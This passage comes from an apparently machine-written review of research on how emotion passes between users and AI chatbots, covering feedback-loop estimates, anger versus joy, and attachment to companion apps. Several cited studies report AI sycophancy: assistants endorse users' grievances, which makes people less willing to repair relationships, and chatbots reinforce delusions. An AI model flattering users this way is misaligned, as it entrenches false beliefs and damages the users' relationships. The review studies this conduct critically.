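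The product of these two couplings is only 0.02. Fundal and Bizzoni did not estimate how much of each writer's own tone carried over from one passage to the next. But with couplings this weak, a shift in tone would grow only if more than about 85% carried over for both writers.

In an earlier study, *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*, Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025) collected 27 stories that visitors to a Danish science museum wrote with GPT-4o over nine days. Visitors took over one another's stories in turn and made 3,230 contributions. GPT-4o's tone followed the visitors', but the visitors' tone showed no reliable relation to GPT-4o's. If the same were true of conversation, there would be no feedback loop.

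The team also reports a "rubber-band effect", in which the gap between the two parties' tones moved one way early in a visitor's session and back later. Chance produces much of this effect, so it is weaker evidence of a damped loop than it seems. The researchers compared the change from the early to the middle part of a session with the change from the middle to the late part. If the middle happens to be unusually high, the first change is a rise and the second a fall. With random scores, the slope between the two changes would be about −0.5. The team found −0.68 for the visitors and −0.45 when a second model played the visitor.

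Neither study directly measures anyone's mood. A person may enjoy writing a very negative passage, such as the hero's death. A cheerful reply from the model might then fail to change the person's next passage because the next scene is a funeral. Story-writers may also resist a partner's tone to keep control of the story, which someone asking for help with a spreadsheet has no reason to do. The museum visitors were free to test the system's limits, and some typed nonsense. The studies support the finding that models follow people more than people follow models, at least in fiction, but the figures of 0.091 and zero may be too low for ordinary conversation.

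### When two models talk to each other

Conversations between two models are a useful comparison because researchers can keep them going for as long as they like. When Fundal and colleagues replaced the museum visitors with a second copy of the model, each copy's tone followed the other's.

In *Don't Get Too Excited*, Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) ran such conversations between two instances of the same model. They instructed one to play a person in a very positive, excited mood and the other a person in a very negative, excited mood. The two talked for 20 rounds, and a program scored each message. The table gives the average gap in valence between them over ten conversations, on a five-level scale.

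| Model | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 1.4 |

In three of the four models, the gap between the speakers' moods nearly closed. The Llama 3.2 pairs moved quickly towards the mood of the more positive speaker, while the Llama 3 pairs stayed apart until near the end. The Mistral speakers mostly kept their separate moods.

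Two speakers' tones can converge as fast in an amplifying loop as in a damped one, so convergence alone does not prove that a loop is damped. For example, two friends who make each other angrier about a neighbour become more alike as their shared anger grows. The couples equations separate the difference between two speakers' tones from the mood they share. With the estimates for GPT-4 and its users, each step shrinks the difference to about a sixth of its size and the shared mood to about 55% of its strength.

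The models' default tone may also explain the convergence. Fazzi and colleagues found that models instructed to be negative often wrote messages more than two points too positive. The gloomy model may have drifted back to its usual cheerful tone, as it might have with any partner. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) found that simulated group chats with eight models were also more positive than human chats, and more repetitive. To separate drift from contagion, researchers would need to pair the gloomy model with a partner whose tone never changes.

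These results apply only partly to people. A user doesn't have a trained-in cheerful default, and may have a real reason to stay upset.

### Errors in the estimates and differences between users

The estimates of coupling could be too high, because the topic affects both parties' tone. Controlling for each party's previous tone removes only some of the resulting correlation.

The quality of the answers has a similar effect. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding dynamic emotional valence in GenAI interactions*, followed 46 students through 886 exchanges with AI systems during academic writing tasks. They inferred the students' emotions from their messages and later interviews. Among less emotionally stable students who had been neutral, 88% turned negative after a poor answer and 88% turned positive after a good one. A good answer may also sound more confident and upbeat than a poor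 one, so an analysis of tone alone could attribute the student's relief to the assistant's tone.

Errors in scoring messages usually have the opposite effect, making couplings look weaker than they are. But they would have to hide more than half of each coupling in the GPT-4 study for the true values to reach 0.80, which is possible only if the scoring was very poor.

A larger concern is that an average can hide a few users in amplifying loops. If 95 of every 100 users had a coupling of 0.27 and the other five had one of 1.9, the average would still be about 0.35. With GPT-4's coupling at 0.35 and average carry-over, those five users would be in amplifying loops. Such users may be rare, because a coupling of 1.9 means their tone moves almost twice as far as the assistant's.

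Brooding is a more plausible route to amplification. Even if a user and the assistant affected each other's tone only to an average degree, they would enter an amplifying loop if more than about 85% of the user's own tone carried over from one message to the next, compared with the average of 21%. The user wouldn't have to overreact to the assistant, because their low mood would persist and each slightly gloomier reply would add to it before the effect of the previous one had faded.

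The assistant's tone can also persist, because its earlier messages remain in its input. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a related model to 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people with delusions. They found that the chatbots' strongest influence was on their own later messages. The study examined beliefs rather than emotions, in people selected because they had been harmed, but it shows that influence can build up over many turns. Equations that include only the last message would miss some of this effect.

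Coupling may also rise with the strength of the emotion. A linear influence function gives a mild complaint and a furious one the same coupling, but Gottman and Murray allowed the functions to be nonlinear. If both parties reacted disproportionately strongly to extreme messages, small disturbances could fade while large ones grew. Murray's condition applies only near a particular resting point, so a loop that settles after mild annoyance may not settle after rage.

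In Heffner and colleagues' study, the user's effect on GPT-4 rose by about 0.02 with each step down the ranking of twelve topics from most positive to most negative, or roughly 0.2 over the whole range. That is too small to make the loop amplify. GPT-4's share of the explained variation in users' tone also rose, from 46.1% on positive topics to 68.6% on negative ones. But the carry-over of users' own tone fell as topics became more negative, which would raise GPT-4's share even if its effect stayed the same. Participants were also recalling old hurts for a study, so the results don't test what happens when someone is in the middle of a crisis.

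### Judgements of emotion can amplify

One series of experiments found that people and AI can amplify a small error together, though it tested how people judge emotion in faces and did not measure their own moods. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

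The researchers trained an image-recognition program on those answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets. A new group of people then did the task with the program. They gave an answer, saw the program's answer, and could then change their own. This group had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time before using the program. When they worked with it, they chose "more sad" in 56.3% of their first answers on average, and in 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the program's response to the same faces, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying it.

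The program enlarged the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When it could not predict an individual answer well, it could still gain accuracy by choosing the more common one. In an extreme test, the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", and it chose "more sad" every time. It did not enlarge the same small bias when the answers were otherwise accurate.

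When people replaced the program in the same chain, there was no such growth. People who had studied the first group's answers chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, and participants who then worked with them stayed close to their own starting level. The growth also depended on what participants believed they were working with. When the researchers told them that the program was a person, the share of "more sad" answers rose less, to 55.3% in the last block.

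The bias had grown from 3 percentage points above an even split to more than 11. The program amplified the bias, whereas GPT-4 passed on only part of a change in tone, which damped the loop in its conversations. The program also learned from many people's past answers and did not respond to the person using it, so the experiment is closer to the slow loop through training than to a conversation.

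Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the program on the second group's answers, so they observed only one pass around the loop, and further growth is an inference. The participants may also have become more likely to see sadness in strangers' faces without feeling any sadder. The result could still matter in a chat. If an assistant repeatedly describes neutral messages from a user or the user's friends as sad or hostile, the user might learn to read them that way too, and that reading could then change the user's mood.

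An accurate program can have the opposite effect. In another experiment, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, and those who worked with an accurate program made smaller errors in their own later estimates. The researchers did not run that test with emotional faces.

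## Whether anger passes more readily than joy in a chat

There seems to be no experiment comparing how much anger and how much joy users catch from an assistant. The indirect evidence gives little reason to expect the pattern found on Weibo, where users' anger correlated more strongly than their joy. Anger on Weibo was usually directed at a public target rather than the other user. A chat user may instead be angry with the assistant, which usually apologizes. If the user is angry with somebody else, the assistant may agree, which could keep the anger going.

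### Two angry users

One user writes, "You deleted the WRONG column. Again. Are you even reading this?" The assistant answers, "You're right, and I'm sorry. I removed column E when you asked for D. I've put E back." The assistant admits the mistake and fixes it without expressing anger, so the user has no anger to catch from the reply. The user's mood after that will depend mostly on whether the sheet now works, rather than on contagion.

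Another user writes, "Dana presented my analysis as her own, in front of the whole department." The assistant answers, "That's infuriating. She stole your work, and you have every right to be angry." The reply echoes a little of the user's anger with the word "infuriating" and also judges Dana. On the social appraisal account, the judgment should matter more, because it seems to give the user a second opinion that Dana behaved badly, although the assistant knows only what the user wrote.

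The target probably matters less for joy than for anger. A user can expect a cheerful reply whether they are delighted with the assistant or about a new job. This may be one reason the companion chatbots in the Reddit screenshots followed their users' joy about three times as closely as their anger.

### Anger at the assistant

In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) recruited 200 American employees who supervised others. Participants used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to draft a public statement for a toy company facing health complaints, then asked it twice to improve the draft. The researchers randomly assigned them to make these requests angrily, with blame (telling ChatGPT to feel ashamed), with praise (telling it to feel proud) or in a neutral tone.

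Four raters who did not know the assigned tone judged how much the answers improved, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.70 after praise, 3.53 after anger, 3.32 after blame and 2.84 after neutral requests. Only praise and anger differed reliably from neutral. The difference between praise and anger is small compared with the spread of the ratings, so the experiment is not good evidence that either works better.

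The raters judged the quality of the press statements, not how angry or happy they sounded, so the ratings don't show whether ChatGPT's tone followed the user's. Any improvement after an angry request may also have come from a more exact explanation of what was wrong with the draft. Bernays and colleagues controlled for the length of the requests, but not for how specific they were.

The researchers excluded 64 people for not following the instructions to request a public statement of about 400 words, and two more for failing an attention check, which left 131 in the main analysis. Losing a third of the sample after random assignment can leave the groups unequal, although the rule about following instructions concerned the task, not the emotion. The comparisons between tones also appear to treat each person's two improved answers as independent, which would make the differences look more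 certain than they are.

Participants also asked ChatGPT whether the company should warn its customers if doing so might destroy the business and eliminate 200 jobs. This part of the experiment is too unclear to rely on because the abstract and the results section are inconsistent about how anger and blame changed the advice, and the overall differences fell just short of statistical significance.

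Afterwards, participants answered an email from Jamie, an invented subordinate who had forgotten to test a product before its release. People who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile emails than people who had praised it (2.08 against 1.21 on a five-point scale) and expressed more disappointment (2.78 against 1.61). To catch anyone who used a chatbot for this task, the researchers had hidden an instruction in white text to include the word "oblivious". They dropped the 19 emails that contained it and analysed 151.

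The contrast is between blame and praise, so blaming may have made people harsher, praising may have made them kinder, or both. The researchers report no differences involving the neutral group or the people who had acted angry.

Participants were also following instructions, so they may not have felt any of the emotions they expressed. Someone who has just practised telling ChatGPT to be ashamed of its work can reuse the wording when Jamie makes a similar mistake. The user's own manner persisted. This is carry-over in the equations for couples, and it doesn't require the assistant to affect the user.

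### Customers with a real complaint

*Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) examined 461,689 chats from 2016 and 2017 with a mobile phone company's chatbot, which had a woman's name, a cartoon face and a page listing its likes and dislikes. Customers rated their satisfaction in 34,639 of the chats. Those who used angry words were less satisfied if they addressed the chatbot by name, but using the name made no detectable difference among customers who used no angry words.

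Every customer dealt with the same chatbot, so this comparison depends on how customers chose to address it, and some may have used its name out of exasperation. In experiments, the researchers varied the chatbot itself. Participants imagined that a new camera had arrived broken shortly before a trip. In the angry version, they had also faced delays and been passed between representatives on the phone. They then sought help from either a plain "Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", which had a face and wrote in the first person. A parallel experiment used a sad story. The table shows participants' average satisfaction, out of five stars.

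| Story | Plain chatbot | Humanlike chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Sad | 1.90 | 2.53 |

The humanlike chatbot made angry customers less satisfied and sad customers more satisfied. The difference for neutral customers could have been due to chance. A study that combined anger and sadness into one measure of negative emotion could have missed both effects.

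Crolic and colleagues think that customers expect more of a humanlike chatbot, and that angry customers punish it when it disappoints them. In a later experiment, people expected more of Jamie, the humanlike chatbot, than of the other one before the chat (5.50 against 4.94 on a seven-point scale), but afterwards they rated the help from the two about equally. When the chatbot clearly solved the problem, angry customers did not judge the company more harshly for using a humanlike one.

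These experiments measured satisfaction and opinions of the company, not how angry people were after the chat. The story meant to be neutral was also quite annoying. In a pretest, people rated the anger and frustration they would expect to feel at 5.5 out of 7 for that story and 6.1 for the angry one. The chatbots followed scripts and offered menus, so today's assistants should disappoint people less often. But when a warm assistant does fail, its warmth could make an angry user more dissatisfied, even if its replies contain no anger.

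### Anger at somebody else

Assistants often comfort people who are upset with somebody else, and less often take their side. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or sought advice. It answered each post three times, once without a role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other models then scored the replies.

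Three kinds of soothing, such as calling the user's feelings understandable, each appeared in at least 80% of replies. Agreement with the user's account of events and agreement with the user's moral judgement of other people each appeared in at most 40%. Only 18.6% of replies intensified the emotion. Replies written as a friend agreed with the user's account 13 percentage points more often than replies written as a therapist, but were no more likely to intensify the emotion. A reply can therefore strongly support a user's grievance while keeping a calm tone.

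The posts expressed many kinds of distress, so these figures are not specific to anger. Two clinically trained raters agreed only moderately on which replies endorsed the user's view. Chi and colleagues scored only the first reply to each post. They had 94 people rate how helpful and desirable some of the replies were, but did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's emotions.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI's agreement affects people in a conflict. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real dispute, such as one about excluding someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

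Afterwards, people who had talked to the agreeing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. In two further experiments, a total of 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Agreement raised their sense of being right by 2.04 and 1.53 points, and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.45 and 1.03 points. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

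One of the two experiments with imagined disputes also compared a warm, chatty style with a machine-like one. Style had no detectable effect on people's sense of being right or their willingness to repair the relationship. What the reply endorsed mattered more than its style, which fits the distinction between mirroring and validation.

The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people often read neutral replies as agreement. The differences therefore combine the effect of agreement with the effect of disapproval, and the effect of agreement alone may be smaller.

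Cheng and colleagues did not measure anger. According to the 2025 preprint of their paper, they asked participants how right they felt they had been, how willing they were to repair the relationship, and what they thought of the AI. The disputes were also ones in which the user might be at fault, and someone who left a friend out of a party, for example, may feel guilty rather than angry.

### What happens to felt anger

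Li and Shih (2026), in *Managing Anger*, asked 1,208 American participants how angry they felt. The participants described a recent incident at work that had angered them, then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with GPT-4o. The researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was a human expert called Emily Carter.

In every version, GPT-4o offered another way to see the incident, for example that a rude colleague might be having personal problems. In two of the four versions, it also validated the user's emotion and claimed to share it. Its instructions were to match the intensity of the user's feelings and use exclamation marks. One sample line was "Seeing you so disappointed is really bringing me down too."

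Across all versions, anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10 on a seven-point scale. Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, it fell by 0.92 points when the AI only offered another view, and by 1.18 points when it also validated and shared the feeling. The difference is small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation, but if users mainly caught the emotion on display, the more emotional version should have left them angrier.

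This doesn't show that agreeing with an angry user is calming. GPT-4o told users that their anger made sense, but it also gave them a kinder explanation of the other person's behaviour. Li and Shih did not test validation without that explanation, or separate validating the anger from claiming to share it. They also had no group that simply waited, and participants first rated their anger just after writing at least 80 words about the incident, so some of it may have faded without help. Participants also expected to talk to an expert in managing emotions, which may have encouraged them to report feeling calmer.

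In *AI as your ally*, Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025) had 150 people vent to a chatbot in one session and in a journal in another. Participants reported less anger, frustration and fear after venting to the chatbot than after journaling. *When No One's Around to Listen*, an article from the researchers' university, SMU, reports that the participants were undergraduates who spent ten minutes with Snapchat's My AI. It also reports that sadness did not differ significantly between the sessions. Lead author Meilan Hu says in Dolan (2024), *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests*, that the study was too short to show whether the benefits last.

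The students rated their emotions only after each session, so the results show that they were less angry after chatting than after writing, but not that chatting reduced their anger. Writing alone about an irritating person might have increased it.

A follow-up, *Emotional support through AI* (Hu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 279 people to vent to an AI or to what they believed was a human. An AI wrote the replies in both groups, with slight edits in the supposedly human version. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts in the two groups, and people felt more socially supported. None of these outcomes is a measure of anger, and because everyone vented, the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

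The sycophancy experiments measured judgements of who was right, and Li and Shih measured anger, but neither measured both. A user could leave a chat about Dana calmer but more certain that Dana is a thief. A measure of mood would then show a damped loop, even though the chat had strengthened the belief behind the anger. The user might become angry again on seeing Dana at work, and a study that ended with the conversation would miss this. No one has tested this possibility directly.

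### Why a pair differs from an audience

Research on face-to-face mimicry suggests why anger at a conversation partner is harder to pass on than joy. Hess and Fischer (2013) argue that people copy an emotional expression only when they are open to connecting with the person who shows it, and that copying then strengthens the connection. Returning a smile carries little risk, whereas scowling back at an angry person can start a quarrel. *Mimicking emotions*, a review, similarly predicts that people in conflict will not copy each other. In one experiment it describes, people under mental load copied the smiles of individuals described as likeable, but not of those described as aggressive.

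The rule has exceptions. Dijk and Fischer found that people shown displays of happiness, anger, fear and contempt copied both positive and negative emotions to some extent. Fischer, Becker and Veenstra (2012) claim more cautiously, in *Emotional Mimicry in Social Context*, that mimicry is less widespread than earlier research suggested.

An audience can make sharing anger less risky. Van der Schalk, Fischer and colleagues found in *Convergent and Divergent Responses to Emotional Displays of Ingroup and Outgroup* that people copied anger and fear more when the face belonged to a member of their own group. Hess and Blairy (2001) describe earlier research in which viewers were more likely to copy a politician whose beliefs they shared. Weibo users furious about the same bribe were also on the same side.

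A user who complains about Dana likewise invites the assistant to be an ally, so in this respect anger at a third party is more like the anger on Weibo than anger at the assistant is. But a private chat, unlike a Weibo post, has no audience. The assistant also has no group loyalties of its own, so how readily it takes the user's side depends on its training and instructions.

These studies are about people, mostly reacting to faces, and apply to assistants only by analogy. They are more relevant to whether the user would mimic an angry assistant. If the assistant snapped at the user, the theory predicts little mimicry, but the user might still get angry at the insult. The user would then be reacting to what the assistant's anger meant, but this could look like mimicry in a study that compared only the emotions before and after.

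### Comparing anger and joy fairly

The companion-app screenshots allow a direct comparison of anger and joy, but only in how chatbots follow users, and they do not separate anger at the chatbot from anger at others. The nearest comparison for felt mood comes from the text negotiation experiment with scripted accomplices. Angry accomplices worsened their teammates' mood about as much as cheerful ones improved it. But the teammates believed they were dealing with a person, and the mood score did not measure anger and joy separately.

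*Anger Speaks Louder?* (2024) comes close to a suitable design for comparing anger and joy in an assistant. One group received an AI's opinions on moral dilemmas in words alone, while the others received the same words in animated speech balloons that expressed anger or sadness. Keeping the words the same isolates the emotional cue, but the experiment had no joyful version. Heffner and colleagues included both pleasant and painful topics, but they scored messages on a scale from negative to positive, which cannot distinguish anger from sadness.

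A fair test could give users matching good or bad news about the same colleague, Dana. She has either taken credit for the user's analysis or praised it to the whole department, and the user asks the assistant for help writing to her. Users' anger and joy should start out equally intense. The assistant would give equally useful help in every condition. Its replies would vary in whether they share the user's emotion or stay level and, independently, in whether they endorse the user's view of Dana or withhold judgement.

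Users would rate both anger and joy privately before and after the chat. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) provides a ready-made measure of anger, which asks people how angry, aggravated and mad they felt after a chatbot's reply. The joy scale would need to be equally sensitive and leave room for ratings to rise, because someone who starts at six out of seven can go up by only one point.

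Anger and joy should be compared per unit of emotion the assistant shows, because assistants express joy more freely than anger. In a made-up example, users catch the two emotions equally readily: their joy and anger each rise by a quarter of a point for every extra point the assistant shows. If typical replies add two points of joy to good news but only half a point of anger to bad news, the user still gains more joy (half a point) than anger (an eighth of a point).

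Users who are angry with the assistant itself would need a separate test. The assistant could share their anger by criticising its own work, or return it by attacking them. Both replies would score as angry, but they could have opposite effects.

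## Whether a closer relationship with an assistant carries more emotion

On Weibo, users in closer contact resembled each other more in their anger. Someone who has confided in an assistant for a year might likewise catch more of its emotion than someone who started using it yesterday. No study seems to have measured this. Researchers have instead measured loneliness, dependence and grief, which can all change without any emotion passing from the assistant to the user. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues comes nearest to testing this, and it gives no sign that contagion grows with closeness.

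Even between people, Hatfield's group never managed to show that rapport increases contagion.

### Which measures of closeness transfer

Contact is easy to measure with assistants too, since researchers can count messages, minutes per day or months since the user opened an account. But these counts can give different results, and a higher count doesn't necessarily mean a closer relationship. A student who pastes in essays for two hours a day has more contact with the assistant than someone who spends ten minutes each night talking about a divorce, but probably isn't closer to it.

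Reciprocity works less well as a measure of closeness with assistants than it did on Weibo. Few follow links on Weibo were mutual, so mutuality helped to tell friends from fans. An assistant answers practically every message from everybody, so all its users get the same score for reciprocity.

A private chat has no counterpart to shared friends. The network studies had no need to measure memory, because friends remember each other. With an assistant, memory is a product setting, so a user can feel close to an assistant that keeps no record of them, or feel nothing for one that has stored a hundred notes about them.

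That leaves the user's feelings, which also need dividing up. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* separates trust (what a person expects of the system), reliance (handing it a task or a judgement), attachment (emotional closeness) and dependence (which requires evidence of lost control or harm). For example, someone may trust an assistant with a tax return without feeling any attachment to it.

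### Closeness on one side only

When two friends grow closer, each may become more sensitive to the other. With an assistant, the user may be the only one who changes this way. A model without saved memory processes the same words in the same way whether they come from a stranger or from someone who has written every night for a year. Users who feel close to an assistant may well confess more and express more affection, and get different replies as a result, but this doesn't make the model more sensitive to them.

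A closer relationship could strengthen or weaken the user's coupling. On the appraisal account, a user who trusts the assistant should take its apparent worry more seriously. But a long-standing user may have learned that the assistant sounds delighted about everything, and so discount its delight.

Nobody has estimated how much closeness changes the user's coupling. If, as a hypothetical example, it doubled the coupling from the 0.35 estimated for GPT-4's users to 0.70, the product of the two couplings in the couples equations would rise from 0.12 to about 0.25, still well under the limit of 0.65. The loop would stay damped, but a disturbance would fade more slowly, with about 69% of it left after each step instead of 55%.

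The level at which the user's mood settles would change more. The table uses the gloomy user from the earlier example, whose set point is 3 on a scale where 5 is neutral.

| Assistant's set point | User settles at (ordinary coupling) | User settles at (doubled coupling) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0, the bottom of the scale |

If closeness works like this, users who feel close to an assistant benefit more than others when it is cheerful and are harmed more when it is gloomy, even without an amplifying feedback loop.

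### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The best-known trial of regular use comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who were asked to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a form of chat and a type of topic. Participants typed, spoke with a neutral and professional voice, or spoke with an "engaging" voice that was more expressive in sound and wording. Some talked about whatever they liked, while others got a daily prompt that was either personal (such as reflecting on what they were grateful for) or impersonal (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

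After four weeks, people who had used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who had typed. People given personal prompts were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics. The dependence scale measured distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. All these differences were tiny, with coefficients between 0.03 and 0.11 on scales of 1 to 4 for loneliness and 1 to 5 for dependence.

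Loneliness and dependence moved in opposite directions in the personal-topic group, so neither can be used to measure the other. A person can depend on a chatbot that makes them feel less lonely, or be lonely without particularly depending on it.

These comparisons are also not purely experimental, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for daily chat time, which the assigned version itself affected. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day when typing and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Six minutes was therefore ordinary for the engaging voice but high for typing, so the adjustment compares somewhat different kinds of people. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain why participants, on average, became a little less lonely and socialised a little less.

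Participants chose how much to chat beyond the daily minimum. Some averaged one minute a day, and one averaged almost 28. Those who chatted longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people, even after the researchers accounted for where each person had started. This is the trial's most often repeated finding, and it is a correlation. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably chat more and be lonelier at the end, whatever ChatGPT wrote to them, and adjusting for their loneliness on the first day would not account for the breakup.

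The associations with trust and attachment are weaker evidence still, because they come from exploratory analyses of questionnaires. Fang and colleagues report only the statistically significant ones:

| Participants who... | Loneliness | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| chatted longer each day | Higher | Higher |
| trusted the chatbot more | None reported | Higher |
| saw the chatbot as a friend | None reported | Higher |
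| thought the chatbot shared their emotions | None reported | Higher |
| resonated with the chatbot's emotions | Lower | None reported |
| tended to attach strongly to other people | Higher | None reported |

The last row concerns a general tendency towards attachment to others, not a bond with ChatGPT. The researchers measured this tendency at the start.

The trial measured "perceived emotional contagion", meaning whether users believed that their emotions affected the chatbot. Its measure of whether users resonated with the chatbot's emotions comes closer to capturing contagion from the chatbot to the user. People who scored higher on this second measure were less lonely, but this doesn't show whether the emotion they picked up was cheerful or sad, or whether they picked up more of it as the month went on.

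### What the emotional cues count

In a companion study to the trial, Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over several million ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but the classifiers were not built to detect contagion. The same project surveyed roughly 4,000 ChatGPT users, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*.

Fang and colleagues, who used the same classifiers, explain that a first set checks for broad patterns such as loneliness, vulnerability and dependence, and a second set then checks for specific signs. On the user's side, these include sharing problems, seeking support, affectionate language and distress when the chatbot is unavailable. On the chatbot's side, they include personal questions, pet names and claims of sentience.

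These cues show whether a conversation is emotional or intimate, but not how positive it is or whether one party's emotion moved towards the other's. "You're the best, I don't know what I'd do without you" and "I can't cope when you're down" would both count as emotional, but their valence scores would be far apart. The trial counted cues per message and the platform study counted them per conversation, so their percentages aren't comparable.

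In the trial, the engaging voice sounded happier than the neutral one and its words scored as more positive, but users did not consistently become more emotional in return. Typed chats drew the most emotional messages from users. They were also the ones in which the user and the chatbot disclosed about the same amount about themselves, which Fang and colleagues interpreted as a sign of mirroring. Equal averages are weak evidence of mirroring, because two parties can disclose the same amount over a month without either responding to the other.

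### Mood and attachment over a month

Kirk and colleagues followed users of warm and cold assistants for a month, long enough for some sort of bond to form. The warm assistants' advantage in mood shrank over that time, and so did their advantage in engagement. On a 100-point scale, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold assistants in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

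Attachment showed the opposite pattern, at least by one measure. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. These ratings averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. They rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

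The gap in users' mood between the warm and cold versions narrowed as attachment grew, the opposite of what we would expect if closeness made users more sensitive to an assistant's tone. But users may have got used to the warm manner, which could hide a real increase in sensitivity.

 Nor did participants grow closer in every respect. Their sense that the assistant understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

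The trial also randomised whether the assistant could draw on a participant's earlier chats. This memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the assistant. Four weeks of short chats may be too little for memory to matter, but the result does not support the idea that an assistant's manner is effective because it remembers the user.

Researchers could test the question directly with a version of this design. They could switch some people to a gloomier assistant in the first week and others in the fourth, keep the content of the replies the same, and compare how far each group's mood fell.

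### When users stop

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested the effects of contact with AI assistants by blocking 625 regular ChatGPT users from them for two weeks or, in the control group, one day. The two-week break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks later, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations.

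The two-week break from ChatGPT had no significant effect on participants' emotional state. If ordinary use steadily lifted or lowered mood by contagion, stopping for two weeks might have changed it. But most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so there may have been little emotion to pass on.

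Loneliness probably fell for a different reason. People on the longer break met others in person more often, and some said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI.

The break reduced loneliness more for people with older accounts, but the time people usually spent with AI each day made no difference to the effect. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. The researchers randomised the break but not account age, so people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

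### Disclosure to companion chatbots

Companion apps probably have more users who feel close to the assistant than ChatGPT does. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also shared their chats, which contained 464,687 messages.

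Only 11.8% of respondents gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their favourite chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. The gap was wider among those who used the chatbots intensively and those who were more willing to share personal matters with them.

More disclosure went with lower well-being among people who used the app mainly for companionship (a slope of −0.30), but with slightly higher well-being among those who used it mainly for other reasons (0.08). This difference was clear when the researchers sorted people by their stated main reason for using the app. It was smaller, and could have been due to chance, when they sorted people by how they described their chatbot.

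The well-being measure averages answers to six questions, on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging, so it can't show which of these differed. It also doesn't measure dependence. The intensity scale similarly combines time spent with emotional connection, which a study of tie strength would ideally measure separately.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) overstates the result. The study surveyed users only once, so it cannot show that anything worsened. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the link between companionship use and low well-being was stronger for people with few close friends and relatives.

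### Grief after an update

Some users are close enough to a chatbot to mourn it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In the first, in February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play. In the second, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

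Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

Grief of this kind isn't contagion, because the emotion of a user who mourns a chatbot that has turned cold has not moved towards the chatbot's. The posts do show that a change in an assistant's manner can matter a great deal to a user who feels close to it, and the larger rise on the Replika forum fits the idea that it matters more where the bond is more intimate. But the updates also differed, since one removed a feature overnight and OpenAI had announced the other in advance. Users were also reading each other's posts, so some of the anger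 and sadness may have spread between them.

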